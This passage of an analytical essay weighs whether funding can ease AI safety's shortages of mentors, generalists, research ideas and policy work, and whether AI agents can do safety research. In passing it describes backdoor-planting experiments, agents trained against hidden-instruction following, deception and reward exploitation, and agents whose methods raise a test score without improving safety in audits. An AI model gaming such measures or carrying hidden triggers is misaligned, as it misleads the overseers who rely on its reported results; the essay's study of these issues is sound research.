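| *k* rises to 4 | 30% | 2.6 years | 16% | 4.7 years |
| *d* falls to 0.05 | 25% | 3.1 years | 15% | 5.0 years |

The delayed figures are long-run rates. At these rates, even a field that trains people well would take several years to double its number of mentors from within, while Coefficient Giving's spending on safety research and training doubled in a single year. A field whose budget grows that much faster than its number of mentors will run short of mentors unless it recruits them from elsewhere or gets more from each one.

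The model treats *k* and *p* as independent, but they are not. If a mentor takes four juniors instead of three and teaches each less well, so that *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.075, the number of future mentors stays the same.

The real values of *k*, *p* and *d* are uncertain. A *k* of three matches the MATS programme of winter 2023–24, though MATS is moving to three programmes a year and some mentors may take part in more than one. A tenth of earlier MATS alumni co-founded startups, which gives a hint about *p* because founders usually have to supervise others, though some alumni will lead teams without founding anything. But *p* could be much lower for part-time or remote programmes. There seems to be no published estimate of *d*.

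### What money can change

Money can probably do most for *k*, by paying other people to do part of a mentor's job. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow a research manager, who can help with planning and keep the project moving while the mentor concentrates on the research. One of the 2024 study's authors wrote in the comments that many interviewees wanted something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. The same author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. On these figures, the person with the rare research judgement could guide dozens of people, compared with the three or four a traditional mentor supervises.

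Managers are also easier to find outside the field than researchers with good taste. The 2024 study found that organisations often hired Amplifiers who had little background in AI safety. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS described training more Amplifiers as an easy way to build the field.

Employers disagree about how much a research manager needs to know. Some think a good project manager can learn enough in weeks, while others think anyone without a research background would struggle. In 2024 a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the study, said that a lack of managers was likely to limit the team's growth. The team wanted someone with management skill, experience in a research or engineering setting and enthusiasm for its particular research, and had found the post hard to fill. The MATS author predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements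 if the problem became serious enough, and noted that Google DeepMind had already separated managing people from leading research. If that works elsewhere, part of the mentor shortage comes from expecting one person to do both jobs.

Higher stipends for beginners would probably do little. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 on the advice of its alumni, and in 2026 it still had 17 applicants for every offer. Higher stipends for experienced people, however, could raise *p* and shorten the delay. Someone who has managed engineers for ten years may be ready to supervise others much sooner than a recent graduate, but may be unable to live on MATS's current $5,000 a month, even with housing and meals included.

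Money can also raise *p* by keeping juniors in research after a fellowship. Keeping them was a problem during the funding shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* showed donors fictionalised versions of applications the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for six months of further independent safety research. The fund, which was appealing for donations, said more money would let it pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. Some of the people it turned away might be supervising others by now if it had funded them.

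To lower *d*, nonprofits have to compete with AI companies for people who can already supervise. The pay gap is large even for beginners. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, which would be about $200,000 over a full year. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, or $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time after the program. AI companies can also offer experienced researchers shares, which nonprofits cannot.

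A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for an AI company can no longer supervise the nonprofit's staff, but may still mentor newcomers to the field. MATS draws many of its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The flotation could also lead some Anthropic researchers to move to nonprofits, once they can sell their shares and no longer need a high salary.

Matching company pay is an expensive way to gain mentors. Suppose a field has 100 mentors, and raising each one's pay by $100,000 a year cuts departures from ten a year to five. The raises cost $10 million a year, or $2 million for each mentor who stays. Stipends and computing power for 100 more fellows would cost about $2.7 million at MATS's summer rates. If ten of those fellows became mentors, that would be $270,000 each, plus housing and staff. But they would first need years of paid, supervised research, while the five mentors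 who stayed could supervise people immediately. A funder who needs more mentors soon might reasonably choose the raises.

### Shortages that mentors would not fix

More mentors would not help an organisation that has nobody to run it. Generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and recruiters, run projects rather than do research. In April 2026 the organisers of a new residency for generalists said that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants of whom five or fewer met the basic requirements. They estimated that about seven programmes would train 300 generalists that year. They were recruiting for their own programme, but MATS seems to have reached a similar view, since it added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

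A mentor's time can go unused if a group lacks a generalist. If a group has two researchers ready to supervise but nobody to run recruitment, arrange visas or manage the budget, its next hire should be a head of operations, because a third mentor would only add to the unused time. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from other industries. They have more trouble hiring programme managers and chiefs of staff, because they want experienced people who also know the field well.

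The shortage also varies between employers. In interviews published in 2026, the leader of a small research organisation said hiring generalists was not among its main problems, because its latest vacancy had gone to someone a contact recommended. Another organisation had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks to make a large difference. One experienced field-builder doubted this was typical and thought people making such claims had low standards.

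Outsiders who tried to enter the field, with an average of 15 years of professional experience, gave a different account. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as whether applicants had attended its events and knew its vocabulary, more than professional skill. Seven of the outsiders had come to feel they could not keep trying, and a few were already starting their own projects instead.

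Another gap in governance is experience inside government. Employers told MATS in 2025 that many technically strong candidates did not know how governments make policy, and that reading could teach them only part of it. These candidates needed time in a legislature or government agency, which a safety researcher cannot give them. A funder can pay for a placement, but a public office still has to agree to take them.

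## Whether there are enough research directions worth funding

A newcomer with a mentor, a salary and a capable manager still needs something worthwhile to study. A research direction is a line of research specific enough that a competent researcher could start on it and tell whether it was working.

People who doubt that AI safety research is tractable argue that the available projects don't address the part of the problem on which the rest depends. They rarely say there is nothing to do.

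### The argument that money flows to easier questions

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that almost nobody seemed to be working on the technical challenges he considered most central. He meant the problem of aiming a very capable AI system at any chosen goal, which he thinks is harder than choosing the goal.

His next post explains why he thought most research plans missed this. Soares expects that when AI systems become generally capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations much better than their good behaviour will. A system might pass every safety test at one level of ability and then stop behaving well as it becomes far more capable. A project that makes today's chatbots harder to trick could therefore fully succeed without helping to solve the problem he describes. *Wonder about the hard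 parts of the alignment problem* likewise argues that current plans fail because of hard parts that nobody is on track to solve in time.

Soares objects mainly to what people have chosen to work on. He calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. A funder could in principle change what people work on by paying them to try something else. But MIRI itself turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024, because it had come to think alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

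Grant records give Soares some support. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, cites an analysis that found $28 million of technical safety grants by Open Philanthropy in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) put the foundation's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. The two counts must use different categories, since $12 million plus the roughly $19 million for evaluations and benchmarking exceeds $28 million, but both suggest that alignment got less than half of the money.

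That doesn't show that the money went to the wrong place. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful to governments even if it doesn't solve alignment. The foundation may also have received few good proposals on alignment. But we would expect the same pattern if donors avoid work they cannot monitor, as Benjamin Todd remarked in 2015, because a test gives a clear result within months and a theory of minds may not.

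### A list of 21 areas

The long list of projects in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which Jake Mendel helped to write, is evidence for the other side. The call offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and the foundation said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

Many of the areas include experiments that a machine-learning researcher could start fairly quickly. One is to plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, then check whether standard safety training finds or removes it. Another is to test whether a simple detector can use a model's internal activity to catch subtly harmful behavior. The foundation encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, because it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do useful work.

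Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and warned that it would have a high bar for three others: new kinds of AI model that are easier to understand, clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. The last two are close to what Soares says the field neglects. A high bar may be sensible for them, since it is hard to tell a deep idea from a confused one. But it means the list partly reflects what the foundation felt able to judge. Open Philanthropy itself said that the choice leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important ones.

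The foundation also accepted much of what Soares says. It thought many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe would probably fail as systems became much more capable, and it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working. It did not expect ordinary engineering to solve this problem, and wanted fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave.

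The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much it helps to make the next few generations of AI safe. A commenter on a later post by Soares argued that rough alignment methods may be good enough for systems about as capable as people, which could then help researchers work out how to align their successors. This works only if the methods for aligning each generation are ready before that generation is. The commenter expected AI to take at least a few years to go from ordinary human ability to that of the best human minds, and longer to go far beyond them. If the change took weeks, one generation would have little time to help align the next.

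Some organisations think they have enough to work on. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, will grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It pursues several lines of research at once, so it can double in size without putting twice as many people on the same question. FAR.AI aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but it has not said what would count as a breakthrough, so the target is not a good test of its plans.

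### Research that more people cannot speed up

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) distinguishes parallel research, which many people can divide up and do at once, from serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Serial research takes a certain number of years however many people are available, so Soares doubts the value of extra money for it.

His example of parallel work is studying the first artificial mind once it exists. With good enough tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different part of its thinking. Serial work includes finding the right concepts for understanding minds, which has to happen before anyone can use them. In the worst case, Soares says, a half-finished theory has to wait for a new generation of researchers, who learn it young enough to see the whole problem differently. He thinks this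 happened in quantum physics and in parts of mathematics. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* credits him with another example, general relativity.

Soares imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four serial pieces that take 25 years each.

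Four people can work on the serial pieces while 36 others do the parallel work, which takes them 900 ÷ 36 = 25 years. A field of 4,000 researchers would take just as long as this field of 40, because adding people doesn't speed up the serial pieces. At the $240,000 per researcher in the mentor example, 40 researchers cost $9.6 million a year, and spending more would not finish the work sooner.

Soares used the model to warn against safety research that also makes AI more capable. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, were 26 years away, the field would finish with a year to spare. A project that brought AGI two years closer would then be a disaster, even if it completed all 900 years of parallel work. On this view, some of the projects that funders find easiest to support may do harm.

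More money can make the serial work much more likely to succeed within 25 years, even though it can't shorten that time. The model leaves out this benefit because Soares assumes that the people doing the serial work succeed. Suppose instead that each attempt at a serial piece has a 10% chance of success. With ten independent attempts at each piece, the chance that all four get done in 25 years is about 18%. With 50 attempts at each, it is about 98%. That takes 200 people and costs $48 million a year, which the field could now afford. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because researchers read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so a funder would have to seek out people who disagree.

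There are also ways to make research more parallel. Two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* concludes that extra research effort helps only as far as people can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. The essay treats the means of doing this as an input that can be scarcer than researchers. Open Philanthropy's call included one such means, benchmarks on which groups could compare their methods for understanding models. Benchmarks like these help once people agree what success looks like, and Soares thinks this agreement is missing for the central problem.

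One commenter on Soares's note pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime when governments spend heavily on it. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that the field could use an enormous number of engineers once somebody does. Another commenter noted that studies of existing models also have serial steps, such as finding the best way to interpret the most widely used type of model, so these studies may advance the slow part of the research as well as the fast part.

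Soares calls this a toy model, and nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research is serial. The conclusion depends on how long the longest chain of serial steps takes. If it takes 25 years and AGI arrives in five, neither money nor talent will solve the problem in time. If it takes three years, more funding could help a lot in a field that now lacks staff for the parallel work.

### What open calls can tell us

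Funders can also find out whether good ideas are scarce by offering money to anyone who has one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2025 with the Alignment Project, backed by governments, companies and charities. It started with over £15 million (about $20 million), more than Transformer's figure for Open Philanthropy's alignment grants in 2024. New partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

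UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some grantees brought methods from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

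AISI funded about 60 of 800 applications, or 7.5%, so there was no lack of people with proposals. That success rate doesn't show how many of the proposals were good. Perhaps only those 60 were good, and extra funding would have gone to poor work, or perhaps 300 were good and AISI could afford only 60.

Other open calls have had similar success rates:

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Money |
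|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's grants for systemic safety | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | at most £4 million |
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | about 7.5% | £27 million |
| ACX Grants 2025 (all subjects) | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | not stated |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | not published | not published | unknown | about $40 million planned |

The top row comes from UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced grants of up to £200,000 for protecting hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI. The Alignment Project had at least six times as much money, yet its success rate was almost the same. A bigger budget can attract more applicants, so the success rate may barely change even when money is much less scarce.

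The Alignment Project's growth is more informative. Its 60 grants average £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. AISI spent the extra £12 million on roughly 27 more projects that its reviewers also thought worth funding. Unless it lowered its standards to use the new money, good proposals would have gone unfunded at £15 million. Other good proposals may have gone unfunded even at £27 million. The 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost about £18 million at the same average, but AISI did not say how many it wanted to fund.

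Reviewers' scores would help settle this. If the proposal ranked 61st scored almost as well as the 60th, and the 150th was not far behind, the programme was short of money. If scores dropped sharply after the 60th, it was short of good ideas. Before telling reviewers the budget, a funder could also ask how many proposals they would accept, or it could check a few years later whether rejected applicants just below the cutoff had done worse work than the lowest-scoring winners.

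It would also help to know why funders reject applications. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organiser told 612 rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas. Some were rejected for lack of money, others because nobody could evaluate the idea in enough depth, and others because of conflicts of interest or a poor match with the programme. He didn't count the rejections for each reason, so readers can't tell how much a larger budget or better evaluation would have helped.

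Open Philanthropy said its 2025 call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people applied or won grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* puts the technical safety team's 2025 grants at over $150 million, but that figure covers all the team's grants, so it doesn't show what the call produced.

Even complete data from these calls would reflect the funder's judgement of quality. Soares might consider most of the 60 winners irrelevant to the central problem, and AISI's reviewers might reject a proposal he admired because they could not see how to check its progress.

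When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason, but a shortage of good ideas is unlikely to be the cause, since AISI had just said the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic. AISI has also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to Resolution.

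### Whether extra researchers still add much

The organisers of the residency for generalists that began in 2026 wrote in April of that year that there was too little political will, or ability to coordinate, to get companies and governments to adopt all the technical and policy ideas that were ready to carry out. They thought each additional researcher was adding less than before, especially outside the top tenth of research talent, and that the field was most limited by a shortage of people who can run projects and organisations.

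They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They also thought AI might take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, which would make it less useful to train researchers now. But they offered no measure of what researchers in the top tenth achieve compared with the rest. When they answered objections, they said generalists are harder to find than researchers, but declined to say that generalists have more impact.

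Soares could also accept that another average researcher adds little, but because he thinks the most important idea is missing. The organisers think there are already plenty of good ideas that no one is using. A funder who agrees with them should pay for project managers and campaigns. One who agrees with Soares should look for unusual theorists and fund them to think for years, even though most of them will fail.

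Applications are a poor guide to who will do well, which also makes a claim about the top tenth hard to act on. Suppose a researcher in the top tenth produces ten units of value and everyone else produces one. Trainees chosen no better than at random would then produce an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units each, almost twice what a typical trainee produces. Training programmes can therefore be worth expanding even when most of their graduates add little. The case for expansion weakens if the extra trainees take mentors' time away from the best ones, or if the most able people would have entered the field without help.

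### The case for paying for policy instead

If essential safety research can't be finished before superintelligent AI arrives, it may be better to fund efforts to delay it. Michael Dickens argued in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) that there is a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers will not solve alignment before superintelligent AI exists. He therefore preferred policy work, above all campaigns to persuade governments to pause or slow AI development.

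In Soares's model, if AGI is 24 years away and the research takes 25, adding researchers makes no difference, but delaying AGI by one year gives them time to finish. If AGI is five years away, the delay has to last 20 years, which is far more to ask of governments.

*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay, argues that a safety technique matters only if AI companies use it, and that many companies won't use one that slows them down or costs them money unless the law requires it. This argument doesn't depend on alignment being too hard to solve. According to the essay, research and training groups such as FAR.AI and MATS each received tens of millions of dollars in 2025. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government that year, while the largest AI safety group set up for lobbying spent $310,000.

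Donors to lobbying groups get no tax deduction. The essay gives the example of an American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. The first $25,000 is not deductible, and deducting the rest saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor as much as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group. Lobbying is then the better choice if it does at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar, before counting any employer matching.

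The gap in spending does not show that more money for safety lobbying would work. Lobbying also has a tractability problem, since a company can respond by spending more. The essay describes a bill that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. It passed the Senate as part of a larger bill, but Congress dropped the provision after Nvidia lobbied against it. This is good evidence that lobbying can change a law, but also that a small safety group may lose to a company with far more money.

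The essay counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but one reader named five more of over $1 million each. The essay's author replied that all five seemed to have gone to charities, which can do little lobbying. Another reader said that charities campaigning on AI risk were short of money too, because most large funders dislike advocacy. He added that donors can't easily tell who is good at lobbying, because it is hard to see from outside. He favoured ControlAI, a campaign group that writes openly about its work, but it was accepting only donations of $100,000 or more.

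There may be people ready to do advocacy work if someone pays them. A British commenter with five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in six to twelve months of looking. Another commenter thought the shortage sustained itself, because funders who believe that policy is hard to change spend little on it, and so little changes. One job-seeker's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that advocacy was short of money while research employers were complaining of a shortage of people.

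A donor who moves money to policy still needs a view on the research. A law can require companies to use a safety technique only if one that works exists. Donors who think good techniques already exist have reason to fund campaigns to make companies adopt them. If Soares is right, the central problem would remain unsolved even if every company adopted them, and campaigning for delay would be more useful.

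## Whether money can buy research through computing power and AI labour

A donor who wants to add a human researcher to the field has to wait while that person trains. If AI systems can do the research, the donor can buy it by the hour and start at once. The old claim that money cannot quickly relieve a shortage of people would then no longer hold for any work that AI systems can do.

### Computing power as an ordinary cost

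Human researchers need computing power too, and its cost depends mostly on the size of the model they study. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mainly used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training run took about half an hour on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, 150 runs cost $225.

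Larger models are much more expensive to study. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, slightly more than one H200 chip can hold. Training all the parameters normally needs about eight times that much memory, or at least nine chips, though methods that adjust only a small part of the model need fewer.

MATS's summer 2026 rates work out at about $12,000 of computing power per fellow. At $3 an hour per H200, that would rent two continuously for the 12 weeks, or nine for less than three weeks. This is plenty for experiments on small models but very little for experiments on large ones.

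There seems to be no survey of what nonprofits and universities spend on computing power. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* gives one person's impression that researchers inside AI companies say they gain a lot from having plenty, while those outside don't feel very short of it. The author suspects that they haven't imagined what they could do with more. If so, asking researchers what holds them back will understate the value of computing power, because people plan projects to fit their budgets. The author guesses that safety research could use about $100 million of computing power a year, but adds that researchers would also need the infrastructure to use it.

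Funders have started to offer more support for computing. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger computing budgets, though it has not announced a total. The UK's AI Security Institute lists computing power among the things its Alignment Project supports.

Some research needs access that a grant cannot buy. Anyone can download the models that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments, but for another experiment they retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could provide. Employers told MATS that only people inside the leading companies can study how to build safety techniques into commercial systems. In that work, a fix for one problem must not make the system worse at coding or less accurate.

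Companies also decide what their public models will do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Research with a score

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find ways to retrain models that behave badly. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, whose model did the work. They chose ten failures:

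- giving in to a user's false belief
- obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick
- following instructions hidden in a document
- taking harmful or secret steps to gain power
- saying something the model knows to be false
- making claims that a source does not support
- letting a person's demographic group affect an answer
- revealing or misusing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
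- answering confidently without knowing

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model and receive a score. It could see what the other four had tried.

Three to five tests determined the score. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

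closed share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

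Each failure had one further test that the agents never saw. On that test, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

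Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and since the scores were noisy, the highest was probably due partly to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea raised the score without harming the model's other abilities, though a single round of testing might have fixed some of those ideas.

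An AI researcher cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for a full eight hours of one person's work. Neither figure includes chips or the work of building and checking the tests.

The idle $4 million in the mentor example would buy a million hours of agent work at $4 an hour, or 500 working years of 2,000 hours each. If an agent's hour were as useful as a junior researcher's and needed no supervision, the shortage of mentors would hardly matter.

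### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder kind of task. They took one central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data.

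For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for chips. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original authors then graded the paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

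The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The reviewer of the personas paper found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. That paper's reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow but some minor findings interesting.

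The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but gave them up after small tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent started over when its results were poor.

More money would probably not have saved these papers, because each agent finished with over half of its $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly. A larger budget might have paid for better experiments, but the paper also lacked a new contribution.

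The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. A narrow rejection would therefore be weak evidence, but these papers were far below the standard and exceeded the conference's page limit. The researchers plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

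### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both main experiments, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents learned from each score whether a method had worked. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether a result was interesting, and whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the test was too small.

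Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as identifying whether a photograph contains a bus. They are concerned about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. They think these include choosing research directions and deciding whether the evidence shows that a new AI system is safe to release.

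The second of these can go wrong even if every experiment is sound. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same systems, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and someone who assumes independence underestimates the risk a hundredfold.

Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share blind spots. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on the problem of models giving in to users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods were versions of one technique. In another experiment, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Fifty attempts by copies of one model may therefore be much less likely to produce a success than the fifty independent attempts in the earlier example of serial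 research.

Even research that can be scored depends on someone choosing a good score. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on hidden instructions using only one test, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

### Whether judgement becomes scarcer

Suppose a mentor can properly judge 20 results a month, but four juniors produce only eight. If AI agents produce 200, the number of results the field can rely on rises from eight to 20, and adding more agents doesn't raise it further. A second mentor would then add 20 results a month, rather than the eight they would have added with four juniors, because plenty of results are waiting to be judged. Cheap AI labour therefore makes mentors more valuable, and most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect it to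 do the same for people who can start new lines of research.

Money could buy more safety research if AI systems could make the judgements that now require experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. That suggests agents may not need an experienced researcher to choose a method. However, people had already chosen the failures to work on and the tests to use, and the agents in both groups had read the same research literature.

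Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix the agents' papers with strong human ones and see whether AI reviewers could tell them apart.

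Bowkis and colleagues explain that such training could go wrong because an agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign could be a dangerous system that has already been released. They discuss training agents on tasks that are easier to check, in the hope that good judgement carries over to harder ones, and breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. They regard both as open research problems, so a donor could fund work on them now.

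### A proposal for $100 million grants

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders pay for AI labour in stages. A team would first have to show that a measure of safety improves as spending on AI labour rises. The funder would then quickly provide much more money. The paper's author works at Apollo Research, which is developing a product for monitoring AI systems and would be a natural candidate for such grants.

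| Stage | Computing power and running the research | Staff and other costs | What the team must show to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | $3 million | $2 million | Safety improves with spending |
| Second grant | $10 million | $4 million | Gains continue with little sign of slowing |
| Third grant | $100 million | $8 million | Possible expansion to $1 billion on the same basis |

The three grants total $127 million, of which 89% would go on running the research, so a funder could spend a great deal without hiring many people. The author thinks the approach would suit monitoring and searches for bad behaviour, where teams can measure progress. The author finds current models surprisingly weak at conceptual alignment research and expects many such projects to fail early.

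Both the author and a commenter worry that the agents would improve the measure without improving safety. Chen and colleagues found a possible example when they audited methods from different places in their rankings. In the audit, another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a lower score meant a safer model. For deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. A funder watching only the agents' test scores would have kept paying for gains that the audit did not detect. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they do not claim that this always happens. A funder could reduce the danger by basing the second and third grants on tests that the team has never seen.

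One commenter on the proposal asked what an outside group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, since the companies have better models and more computing power. One answer comes from OpenAI, which said it gave a grant to the Alignment Project because it wants outsiders to do foundational and conceptual work that would still matter if today's main methods failed. That reason supports funding people with different ideas more than it supports paying outsiders to run the companies' own models on a smaller budget.

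### Spending now or waiting for better systems

A donor who expects AI labour to improve could invest now and buy research later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems greatly speed up AI progress. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI systems that can replace human workers would remove the difficulty of hiring.

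If a fund grows by a factor of *g* and each dollar comes to buy *h* times as much research, a donor who waits can buy *gh* times as much. With tenfold growth and research at a fifth of today's price, that would be 50 times as much. Waiting would then be better unless the delay reduced the research's value by more than 98%, which could happen if the research arrived after the decisions it was meant to inform.

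Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other future donors also own AI shares. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now could provide half of the year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' $100 billion a year would have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share would be about 1%. Even if the others start with $40 billion a year, Alexander Berger's projection for new American giving to all causes, the share would be only about 2%. The argument matters most if extra money from other donors makes each dollar less useful, which depends on how much work AI systems can absorb by then.

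Manifund recommends that large donors give away 30 to 50% of their philanthropic money before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% MacAskill estimated in a draft. Manifund has an interest in early giving, since it distributes donations and suggests its own programme as one place to send $100 million. An older model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* falls between the two, at 5% a year if transformative AI is a decade away, or roughly 15% over three years. But it assumes that money produces research immediately, so it leaves out the time organisations need to grow.

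The two sides agree more than these percentages suggest. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that the best use of money now will often be whatever helps donors give more effectively later. If AI labour will lack judgement, that could mean training people to assess research, building tests that are hard to game, and giving organisations practice in managing AI researchers. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well may require successive real-world attempts that AI labour cannot speed up. Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

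A donor who waits to buy AI labour also needs someone willing to sell it. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want the chips for their own research, which could raise the price of AI labour just when donors planned to buy it. The companies might also keep their best models to themselves or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, sell a version that is less able to do the research.

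## What the claim does to the public-goods case for more spending

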